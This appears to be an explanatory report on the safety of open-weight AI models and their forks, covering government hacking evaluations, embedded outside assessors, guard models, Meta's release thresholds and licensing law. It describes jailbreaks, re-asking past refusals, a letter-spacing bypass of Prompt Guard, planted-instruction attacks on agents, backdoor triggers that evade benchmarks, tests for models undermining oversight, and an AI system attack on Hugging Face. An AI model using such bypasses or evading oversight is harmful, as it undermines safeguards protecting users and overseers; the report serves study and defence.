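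It is unclear whether Meta still maintains its safety tools. In September 2026, five months after Muse Spark, Meta's developer site still offered Llama Protections, its collection of safety tools, and a Llama Defenders Program. But all the site's latest updates were about Muse products, and the listing gave no dates for the safety tools, so it is weak evidence that anyone has updated CyberSecEval since April. An old test of insecure code still works on an old model, but it won't include newer attacks.

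If Meta has stopped work on CyberSecEval, outsiders can continue developing it, though they can't do the same for Llama. A testing tool is ordinary source code, so the experience of OpenTofu and Valkey applies to it almost directly. It needs a company willing to pay someone to do the work.

### Testing tools under new owners

Larger firms have bought several companies that make AI testing and security tools. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025, and Check Point bought Lakera the same year. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose software runs test prompts and automated attacks against AI applications.

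OpenAI said it expected to keep developing Promptfoo's open source version, a statement of intent much like the one Redis made in 2018. Protect AI had published LLM Guard, which filters prompts and answers, and ModelScan, which looks for malicious code in model files. Their open licences still cover existing versions but don't oblige Palo Alto Networks to write new ones. Lakera mainly sold a hosted service, so its customers had little code to fork.

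Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI also creates a conflict of interest, because people use the tool to compare OpenAI's models with open-weight rivals. Users can read the code to check that it treats every model alike. A subtler risk is that OpenAI will neglect features that only matter for an abandoned Llama model, since it has little reason to spend its engineers' time on them.

### A test of hacking ability

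AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) is the clearest published example of an outside evaluation. AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models released some months earlier.

One part used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technically minded novice could manage the easiest 18, while the hardest eight need about ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

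The other part tested whether a model could carry out a whole attack by itself. Experts built a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which the attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates this would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI recorded how many steps it completed. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4 Pro completed fewer steps than an older and weaker Anthropic model.

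| Model | Cost of one attempt on the network | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 or 4.6 (closed) | about $85 | about $850 |
| GLM-5.2 (open weights) | about $46 | about $460 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open weights) | $1.19 | about $12 |

These costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so it may have paid different amounts. Even so, a volunteer project could afford the computing. It couldn't easily afford the experts who built the network, or an evaluator who can tell why a model got stuck. Even AISI could not always tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

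The simulated network had no defenders, so success there doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Safeguards barely affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model, whose weights came out in November, matched an Anthropic model from June on three harder simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed about the same, while the models anyone can download have become more capable.

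### What CAISI found

CAISI has tested a wider range of behaviour. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also twelve times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they worked with, and in simulations they sent phishing emails and ran malware. The American models included gpt-oss, which also has open weights, so the difference may come more from the developers' safety training than from openness.

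The announcement quoted the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read CAISI's results with some care. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 is more reassuring, because CAISI committed to nine benchmarks before seeing any results and reported that DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use than a comparable American one on five of seven tests.

That evaluation also shows why outsiders should repeat a developer's tests and add their own. V4 Pro looked about two months behind the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, which included two sets of tasks that aren't public.

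CAISI combined the benchmarks by treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, give or take 28, and Opus 4.6 scored 999. A fork's maintainers could put their model and its original on the same kind of scale, but 28 points correspond to a change of about 17% in the odds. A fork that had become slightly worse would probably look unchanged unless they compared the two task by task.

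To make sure it had set the model up correctly, CAISI repeated one of the science tests that DeepSeek had reported and checked that the scores agreed. Someone taking over a fork should likewise reproduce a published score for the original model before testing any version they have trained.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 also covered safeguards. NIST (2026) reports that the model appeared more resistant to jailbreaks and hijacking than other Chinese open-weight models, but notes that the tests used only prompts and that people who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs scripts in Chrome. CAISI reports that K3 scored 32%, the highest of any open-weight model at the time. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2% and that K3's safeguards did not block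 the work.

### Originals and derivatives

All of these government evaluations, and the later test of GLM-5.3 on NIST's running list, examined models as their developers had released them. This is almost inevitable given how the institutes choose models. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each might be the open-weight model most capable of hacking, and the White House has told CAISI to evaluate the most advanced Chinese models. A well-maintained fork of Llama 3.1 would not meet either criterion, no matter how many people used it.

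Universities have done more work on derivatives, but mostly on ones they made themselves for an experiment. Han and Takahashi audited 20 public derivatives, while Meta's models alone have 38,818 derivatives. Companies test derivatives when they have something to sell, as OctoAI did with WizardLM-2, which Microsoft had fine-tuned from a Mistral model.

Only some of the results from evaluating the original model apply to a fork. If GLM-5.2 can break into a simulated network, its derivatives probably can too, unless their makers damaged them. Its resistance to jailbreaks is a much less reliable predictor of theirs, since a few hours of fine-tuning can change it.

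The institutes can't test every derivative, but they could test the ten most downloaded from each big model line, which would cover many more users than ten chosen at random. Once the tasks and software exist, testing another model takes little computing, so staff time would be the larger expense. The results might be less interesting to a government that wants to know how far ahead its rivals are, but they would be more useful to a company deciding whether to deploy one of those models.

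### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Closed developers have meanwhile begun giving a few outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The team's six members work at Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can have some sensitive details removed.

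METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with a public benchmark.

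OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own training or oversight. If all six work full time, that is two person-years on one kind of risk.

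Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. OpenAI covers computing and office space but pays no fee. OpenAI also approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings.

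Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access doesn't compare to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat. Employees notice things that outsiders don't know to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

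None of this helps a fork directly, because the assessors study models that their developers are still working on, and nobody at the company is still working on a closed line. Meta took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used them. So in the weeks before Meta announced Muse Spark, outsiders were learning about its newest models, while the maintainers of Llama derivatives got no comparable help.

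### Can anyone inspect an open-weight model?

Supporters of open weights often argue that outsiders don't need permission, because anyone can download the model and examine it. In some ways this gives outsiders better access than the assessors have. Transluce had to negotiate six weeks of access to the raw reasoning of a few OpenAI models, while anyone who runs DeepSeek V4 Pro can read its reasoning indefinitely, publish all of it, and measure or alter the network's internal activity. AISI notes that some of its safety research requires access to weights.

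A weights file contains only the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and response to warnings. For this reason, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment inside companies, with detailed reports at least quarterly.

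The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The committee's chairmen want American companies to use fewer Chinese models, so they have reason to stress the danger, but the technical point applies to any developer's model. If a model has been trained to behave badly only when it sees a particular phrase, a tester who doesn't know the phrase could run every public benchmark without finding the behaviour. Reading the model's billions of weights won't reveal it either.

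Apart from academic studies of fine-tuning, evaluators in most of the prominent work tested open-weight models much as they would closed ones, by sending prompts and scoring the answers. One exception came from a developer, though open weights let anyone run the same sort of test. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned it for harm to estimate the worst case, and METR reviewed the method.

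Expertise is probably scarcer than access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of Anthropic's programme that skilled evaluators and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A fork can get repeatable tests for almost nothing by running Inspect or EleutherAI's harness on the last official model and publishing the settings with the scores. It needs a sponsor to pay for skilled evaluators, and so far funders have mostly wanted evaluations of the newest models.

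## Open core: which safety features are published and which are kept

The original developer already has some of the protection that a fork lacks, but keeps it for its own customers. Software vendors have long sold security features this way. Users can end up getting such features for free, as they did with Elasticsearch and Terraform, but this depends a lot on rivals.

### Login and encryption in Elasticsearch

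The free version of Elasticsearch used to have no login by default, so anyone who could connect to a server could read its data. The Hacker News (2019) reported that thousands of poorly configured servers had exposed the data of millions of users. Elastic required a paid Gold subscription for user accounts, encrypted connections and roles that limited what each user could see.

On 20 May 2019, Elastic made these basic security features free but kept charging for single sign-on, connections to company directories, and rules that hide particular documents or fields. This gave small users basic protection while leaving large organisations a reason to pay.

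Ten weeks earlier, on 11 March, Amazon had released Open Distro for Elasticsearch, a free package that added login, encryption and access control to Elastic's open source code. Packt Hub (2019) quotes a user who had been about to switch to Amazon's package for two of these features. He guessed that "the pressure by AWS worked".

One user's guess is weak evidence, but earlier pressures had not persuaded Elastic to stop charging for security features. Search Guard, a rival that sells security for Elasticsearch, says it started work in 2013 and always had a free open source edition with logins, roles and encryption. In January 2017, criminals deleted data from thousands of unprotected Elasticsearch servers and demanded ransoms, yet Elastic kept charging for more than two years. In 2019, one of the world's largest cloud companies began distributing Elasticsearch with free security features that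 used Search Guard's code. Competition probably explains when Elastic stopped charging, although the continuing leaks must have made the charge harder to defend.

The features were free to use but did not become open source. RedMonk describes how Elastic mixed open and proprietary code in its main repository to make it harder for companies like Amazon to reuse the open part. When Amazon forked Elasticsearch in 2021, it couldn't take Elastic's security code, so Amazon used the code from its own package. A fork of a model is in the same position if the developer lets everyone use a filter for free but not copy it.

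Many servers also stayed unprotected because administrators had to switch the free features on. Elastic did not turn them on by default until version 8.0, in February 2022.

### Encrypted state in OpenTofu

Terraform records everything it manages in a state file, which can include passwords and keys in readable text. Users had been asking since at least 2016 for Terraform to encrypt this file before storing it. HashiCorp instead relied on the storage service to encrypt it, which protects the file from someone who steals a disk but not from someone who has permission to download it. OpenTofu added encryption on the user's own computer in version 1.7, released on 30 April 2024, eight months after the fork.

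Competition explains this change less well. HashiCorp had not been selling the feature, so OpenTofu, unlike Amazon, wasn't undercutting a paid product. OpenTofu did need to give people a reason to switch, and a popular request that HashiCorp had left open for years was an obvious choice. HashiCorp responded to the same worry with Terraform 1.10, released in November 2024, which can handle some secrets without writing them to the state file.

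OpenTofu's users got a protection that the original lacked. Amazon and OpenTofu could both build the missing features because login and encryption are ordinary code that programmers have known how to write for decades. Outsiders can also build some AI safeguards easily, but others depend on data or servers that they don't have.

### Where AI developers put their safeguards

A developer can train a safeguard into the weights, publish it as a separate tool, or run it only on its own servers. Most large developers do all three.

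| Developer | Trained into the weights | Published separately | On the hosted service only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Refusals in Llama and the open Muse models | Llama Guard, LlamaFirewall | Filters and monitoring in Meta AI |
| OpenAI | Refusals in gpt-oss | gpt-oss-safeguard | Internal classifiers, account bans |
| Alibaba | Refusals in Qwen | Qwen3Guard | Content checks on Alibaba's cloud |
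| Mistral | Some refusals | Suggested safety instructions | A moderation service |
| DeepSeek | Refusals in R1 | A description of its risk control system | The system itself |

In a paper on its R1 reasoning model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek compared the bare model, which is what people download, with the same model behind its hosted risk control system. On DeepSeek's own test questions, about 25% of answers were unsafe without the system and about 9% with it. When the testers disguised the questions with jailbreaks, about 86% were unsafe without the system and about 4% with it.

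The system searches each conversation for risky terms, then has another DeepSeek model check the conversations it flags against written rules. The paper includes the second model's instructions, so a company that hosts R1 could build something similar without DeepSeek's help.

### How guard models work

Meta first published Llama Guard, a language model it fine-tuned to classify text, in December 2023. The model takes a conversation and a list of hazards as input, labels the conversation "safe" or "unsafe", and, if unsafe, identifies the hazard. Because it needs only text, it works with any language model.

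An operator can also use the probability that the guard model gives to "unsafe" and block anything above a threshold τ:

block the text x if p(unsafe | x) > τ

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful, and a guard model catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 harmful and about 2,000 harmless ones. Even a fairly accurate guard model can therefore cause a lot of over-refusal when few requests are harmful.

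Newer guard models give operators more control over this trade-off. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, published in September 2025, has up to 8 billion parameters. Its third label, "controversial", marks content that a children's service could block and a crime writer's tool could allow. One version checks an answer as the main model writes it, so the operator can stop a harmful answer partway through.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, published the following month, takes a policy the operator has written and reasons about whether a text breaks it. A maintainer can add a rule by editing the policy, whereas a guard model with fixed categories may need retraining.

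OpenAI based this tool on an internal one called Safety Reasoner, which it did not publish. On its own services, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to decide which conversations the slower reasoning model should examine. It said that in some recent launches, safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing. Outsiders got one important component but have to build the rest of the system and pay to run it.

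### Tools for agents and for selected partners

LlamaFirewall, which Meta published in April 2025, protects agents. It scans incoming text for instructions planted by an attacker, such as an order to forward the user's email. It also checks the agent's reasoning for signs that it has abandoned the user's task, and looks for insecure code. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its April 2026 rules for managing catastrophic risks, mentions that Meta uses LlamaFirewall in its own deployments.

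Meta shares some other tools, including detectors for AI-generated speech, only with partners in its Llama Defenders Program. Such a detector is less useful once scammers have a copy, because they can keep adjusting a fake voice until the detector misses it.

The framework suggests that Meta may also use the programme if a model becomes dangerously good at finding security flaws. Defenders, such as large software companies, widely used open source projects and security services, would get the model first so they could repair flaws before attackers had the same help. But a small group maintaining a fork of Llama might have trouble qualifying.

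Mistral launched its moderation service in November 2024 and runs the classifier on its own servers. Someone who runs a Mistral model privately would have to send users' conversations to Mistral to use the classifier, which could defeat the purpose of running the model privately. The sensible alternative is another company's published guard model.

### Meta's rules for opening a closed model

Meta promises to update a model's risk report promptly if a change materially alters its earlier assessment, and gives a move from closed to open release as an example.

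Testers also have to assume a stronger attacker when the weights are open. For a closed model, Meta considers people who can only send prompts, including skilled jailbreakers. For open weights, it adds people "capable of modifying model behavior through continued training". Meta says that before an open release it will also train the model on dangerous subjects itself, to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it.

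On 7 April 2026, Meta changed its framework's label for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which allows it to release such a model once safeguards have lowered the risk. The next day, it announced Muse Spark, whose chemical and biological abilities Meta assessed as likely high risk before safeguards.

The new rule is much easier to satisfy with a closed model than with open weights, because Meta can keep a closed model's filters running and improve them. Users of open weights can leave out any separate filter, so Meta would have to rely mostly on safeguards in the weights, and those would have to survive retraining. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, even thousands of extra refusals did not achieve this. Read strictly, the framework would allow an open release of a high-risk model only if Meta had found a much more durable kind of safety training. Otherwise,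 Meta would have to conclude that the model was not high risk before releasing it openly.

### The example thresholds

The framework gives example pass marks. On BioTIER, SecureBio's set of hazardous biology requests, at least 80% of a model's answers must be refusals or otherwise safe. The mark drops to 40% when testers use "a typical adversarial attack portfolio", meaning a collection of common jailbreaks. Meta may raise these marks for more capable models or riskier releases.

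Meta's hosted models easily pass the 80% mark. Even the mode that reasons for longer scored 95.4%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*. Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight models in Meta's earlier comparison, would probably have scored below 80%.

The 40% mark is ambiguous. It might require a model to refuse 40% of requests under each jailbreak separately, or to refuse the same 40% under every jailbreak in the collection, which would be much stricter.

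On the looser reading, the mark offers little protection against someone who runs the model at home and can try as often as they like. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of refusal, the model would refuse five times in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). The true figure would be higher, because a model that refuses once is more likely to refuse again. A hosted service can cut the attempts short by suspending the account after the third one, but the developer of a downloaded model has no account to suspend.

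The first hacking test is stricter. Meta gives the model simple security challenges and counts one as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. If p is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the model solves the challenge with probability

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that reaches 75% in any category has to take harder tests, and Meta treats it as high risk until they are finished. By this formula, a p of only about 13% is enough to reach 75%. For an open release, Meta also tests the model after fine-tuning it to hack better. The final rating depends on realistic tasks, such as taking over a defended company network without setting off an alarm.

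Other pass marks seem rather generous. Once a model can do certain long or deceptive tasks, Meta requires it to score at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and to misbehave in at most 50% of the scenarios in a test of agents. The first Muse Spark misbehaved in 47.7% of scenarios in what appears to be the same kind of agent test, so it would have passed narrowly. Version 1.1 misbehaved in 1.1%, which suggests that Meta could set a much stricter limit.

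These thresholds may already be out of date, because when Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, it cited a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may set different ones. In the April version, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk decides whether to release a model, so outsiders can judge the decision only from what Meta publishes.

### What Muse Glimmer contains

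The framework didn't formally apply to Muse Glimmer because Meta considered the model generally less capable than Muse Spark and therefore not "Frontier AI". Meta assessed it anyway. According to Meta's description, which Unsloth reposted, the model's risk is moderate or lower in all three areas. Meta tested its chemical and biological abilities but inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from Muse Spark's.

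Meta argued partly that stronger open-weight models were already available. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Glimmer on all six chemical and biological tests in the description, so Meta thought Glimmer was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a reasonable argument about a single release, but the framework's baseline is what an attacker could do without any general-purpose AI. If developers compare each new model only with those already published, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single release looking dangerous.

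Glimmer runs on people's own computers, where it may read their files and email, so Meta put its privacy protection in the weights. Meta trained the model on synthetic examples to recognise sensitive information and to share no more than a task requires. The table compares Glimmer with two other open-weight models of similar size. Lower is better in the first and third rows, and higher is better in the others.

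| Measure | Muse Glimmer 30B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violations | 26.4 | 12.1 | 53.4 |
| Coverage of information the task needed | 64.8 | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| Success rate of planted instructions | 28.4 | 25.6 | 40.3 |
| Usefulness in the same test | 94.2 | 90.8 | 92.7 |

Glimmer violated privacy about half as often as Qwen while sharing almost as much of the information that tasks required. Google's Gemma did better on privacy, perhaps partly because it shared less information of every kind. This resembles over-refusal, since an assistant that never shares the user's address can't order them a taxi.

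Planted instructions still succeeded against Glimmer more than a quarter of the time, which is too often for an agent with access to someone's email. Meta strongly recommends additional guardrails and suggests asking a person to confirm any action that can't be undone, but the release doesn't include a guard model.

Meta's description doesn't make clear which filter an operator should use. Meta writes that it tested systems composed of "Muse Glimmer models and those safeguards" but doesn't name the safeguards. In its description of Llama 3.1, Meta used nearly the same sentence but named Llama Guard 3. Meta may have adapted the old text and removed the name. An operator who wants to reproduce the tests would need to know which safeguards Meta ran, because the scores for the whole system may be much better than those for the weights alone.

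Most people with an ordinary computer will use one of Glimmer's two compressed versions. Meta reports that compression lowered average accuracy across 15 benchmarks by 0.2% in one version and 1.0% in the other. Neither figure measures compression's effect on refusals or privacy, so anyone building on a compressed version should test those separately.

### Extra safety training for Muse Spark Open

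In software, the free edition usually has fewer security features than the paid one. Meta instead gave Muse Spark Open, the public version, more safety training than the hosted one.

This doesn't make the downloaded model safer overall than the hosted one. Meta's service adds filters and monitoring to the model's refusals, and the extra training replaces only part of that protection. Training can help the model recognise more disguised requests, but the model still can't tell when the same person has sent forty related questions over a month.

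A fork of Muse Spark Open still starts with better refusals than it would have if Meta had published the hosted model's weights. But fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals, and PyTorch's announcement invites developers to fine-tune the model. Meta could help by publishing a few hundred of its safety examples for developers to mix into their own training data. Attackers could study those examples too, but the evidence from Hsiung and colleagues suggests that this would help them only a little.

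Muse Spark Open also shares its base model with the closed Muse Spark 1.3, so a fault from the base model's training is likely to be in both. If Meta fixes it in version 1.3 through later training, people with the open weights won't get the fix, but they could compare their model's answers with version 1.3's through Meta's paid service.

### The evaluation report

When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it published less about the model than it had about some of its hosted models. Meta had produced a long evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, a model available only through its services. The open model came with a model card with detailed results, a separate account of Meta's benchmark methods, and a promise that the full evaluation report would be "available soon".

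A model card is a short description that accompanies a model. Under the April framework, Meta promises a much more detailed report for each major release, open or closed. It should include the reasons for releasing the model, the attacks Meta tried, how much time and access the testers had, and any known problems with the tests. Meta may publish these reports "in a timely manner", so a short delay doesn't necessarily break the rules.

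A delay in publishing the report matters more for open weights, because Meta can't recall the copies that people download before outsiders have read it. Publishing the report a week or two before the weights would be little trouble for Meta and would give outsiders a chance to object.

For anyone considering a fork, the first results to look for are those from harmful fine-tuning. They would show what the model can do without its refusals and whether the extra safety training made those refusals harder to remove. They would also help explain how Meta approved the open version even though it had rated the first Muse Spark, an earlier and presumably weaker model, as likely high risk before safeguards.

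### Why developers keep some safeguards

Developers may keep a safeguard private because they can sell it, because attackers could study a published copy, or because it only works on a server. The table lists several features and the most likely reason for keeping each one private.

| Feature kept back | Most likely reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic's login and encryption, until 2019 | Revenue | Elastic charged for them until Amazon offered free ones |
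| Mistral's moderation model | Revenue | Other developers publish similar models |
| Details of the filters behind Meta AI | Secrecy | Meta says that publishing them would weaken the protection |
| Weapons tests and red-team prompts | Secrecy | Attackers could use them directly |
| Monitoring and account bans | Need for a host | They depend on logs and accounts |
| Fewer refusals for trusted users | Need for a host, perhaps also revenue | The operator must know who the user is |

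Revenue explains little about which safeguards AI companies publish and which they keep. Meta, OpenAI and Alibaba give away guard models that they could have sold. Their customers are mainly paying for a capable model, and a free guard model makes a company's open weights more attractive to businesses. Mistral keeps its classifier on its own servers, but even there the evidence for a revenue motive is weak, because a small company might also do this to make the classifier easy to update.

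Money may matter more for access with fewer refusals. Meta plans to offer some hacking abilities to "qualified and trusted customers", and wants to let trusted scientists use chemical and biological abilities with weaker safeguards. Such access could reduce over-refusal for people with legitimate work, and some would probably pay for it. A downloaded model can't check anyone's credentials, so its maker has to choose one level of refusal for everybody.

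An attacker with a copy of a safety filter can test thousands of phrasings in private until one gets through. This argument for secrecy sounds odd to people who work in software security, where experts generally distrust protection that depends on hiding the code. Amazon could safely publish the code for its login system because an attacker who read it still wouldn't know anyone's password. A filter has no equivalent secret, so its only defence is its ability to recognise harmful text.

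This has already happened with Prompt Guard, a small model Meta published to detect jailbreaks and planted instructions. In July 2024, researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence compared its weights with those of the Microsoft model Meta had built it from. The values for single letters had hardly changed, so they tried putting a space between every letter of an attack. Prompt Guard then missed nearly all the attacks it had previously caught.

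But publication also helped get the fault fixed. The researchers told Meta and the public what they had found, and Meta made the next version, in April 2025, more resistant to the trick. If Prompt Guard had been secret, criminals might still have found the weakness by trial and error, and other companies would not have known to check their own filters for it. Secrecy also benefits a company whose filters work poorly, because nobody outside can tell.

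A reasonable compromise is to publish the guard model and keep the settings private. With gpt-oss-safeguard, an attacker can download the same classifier the operator uses but doesn't know the operator's policy. This gives only modest protection, because most policies will forbid much the same things. Secrecy is easier to justify for test questions, and Meta hides some of its safety tests even from the teams that train its models.

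There is hardly anything to publish for monitoring. The code that counts suspicious requests is probably ordinary, and its usefulness comes from the record of what each account has done. With that record, an operator can overlook a single alarm that may be false and investigate a user who triggers ten in a week.

### Published tools when the line closes

Closing a model line does less harm to its published tools than to its models. Llama Guard still works on answers from both Qwen and Llama, so a company that changes models can keep its filter. Guard models are also much smaller than the largest models they protect, so they are cheaper to retrain. Ai2 has published training data for one. A group that could not afford to maintain a 400-billion-parameter Llama fork might manage to keep a guard model up to date.

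Somebody has to keep filters up to date, though, as people invent new jailbreaks. When Meta was still releasing Llama models, it fixed Prompt Guard about nine months after Robust Intelligence found a way around it. If someone finds a similar trick today, users can't be sure that anyone at Meta will respond. In September 2026, Meta listed no guard model with the Muse name among its safety tools for developers.

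Meta has its own reason to maintain LlamaFirewall as long as its products depend on it. But it could improve a private copy and leave the public one unchanged, and outsiders might not notice for a long time. Users could check the dates of recent changes and test whether the public version catches a few new attacks.

People can't fork a tool that they can reach only through a server. If Mistral shut down its moderation service, its users would have to find another filter at once. A fork's maintainers therefore have good reason to prefer a published guard model, even if a hosted one scores slightly better. They should also include the guard model in the standard installation, since many people ran Elasticsearch without a password long after the login feature became free.

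## Who must answer for a modified model

An operator who leaves out the guard model usually breaks no law or licence. The same is true in most cases of someone who fine-tunes a model, weakens its refusals without noticing and uploads the result. Legal duties to test or repair models fall mainly on the developers of the very largest ones and on companies that sell finished products.

### What licences pass on

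When a model is released under a standard open source licence such as Apache 2.0, people who share a modified version must keep the licence text and the copyright notices. The model comes "as is", with no promise that it is safe, and Meta's Llama licence has a similar disclaimer. If a company's Llama derivative gives a customer dangerous advice, the company will find it hard to recover its losses from Meta or from whoever did the fine-tuning.

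A disclaimer doesn't bind an injured person who never accepted the licence. In the EU, disclaimers will protect companies even less, because new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and companies can't contract out of them. Under them, someone who substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. The rules exempt free and open source software supplied outside commercial activity, which should protect most hobbyists.

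Some licences also forbid particular uses. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found such licences on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face and open source licences on 61.5%. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found custom licences with a use policy, such as Llama's, on 17.8% of 500 leading models. Developers who attach a use policy to an ordinary open source licence may gain nothing, because the licence often overrides it.

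These restrictions reach a derivative's users only if each person in the chain passes them on. Google's Gemma licence, for example, required anyone who shared a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. But *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found that licences tend to change from restrictive to permissive as people modify models. Some derivatives of non-commercial models carry the MIT licence, which allows sale. The new licence can't grant rights that the derivative's maker never had, but the next user has little reason to suspect a problem.

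Applications drop the licence terms even more often. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced models into software on GitHub and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application dropped restrictive clauses. Only 0.4% of applications using models with use-restricted licences kept a licence of that kind. Counting the rest as breaches would probably overstate the number, since many applications only download the model when they run and don't redistribute it.

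Permissive licence terms also get lost. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8% of models labelled permissive lacked the full licence text. Only 5.75% of applications using models with complete notices preserved those notices. Missing notices make it harder to tell which applications contain a faulty model.

Better record-keeping would still do little for safety. Use restrictions prohibit certain uses of a model, but they don't require anyone to test or repair it. Normally only the original developer is entitled to enforce them, and a company that has moved on to newer models has little reason to take action against someone who violates the terms of an old one.

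### What the EU AI Act asks of a provider

The AI Act puts its duties on a model's provider, whoever develops the model and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must write technical documentation, give information about it to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

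Providers of free and open source models are exempt from the first two obligations but must still provide the copyright policy and the summary. The exemption applies only if the licence lets anyone use, modify and share the model without paying. It doesn't apply if the licence sets limits based on the number of users or requires a separate licence for commercial use. Llama's licence fails because companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission. Muse Spark Open's licence almost certainly fails too, because of its revenue threshold. Its ban on military use might be acceptable, since the Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions.

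So far these duties are mostly paperwork. Serious testing becomes compulsory when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The open source exemption no longer applies to these models, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, observed that it therefore ends about where frontier models begin.

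Providers can follow a code of practice to show that they comply, but Kitson reports that Meta has refused to sign it. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain their own methods of complying, and may ask them for more information.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become its provider. The Commission's guidelines set an approximate threshold of one third of the computing used to train the original. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1, takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. The threshold for modifying that model is therefore 2.4 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁹, which is 5,000 times less than the threshold.

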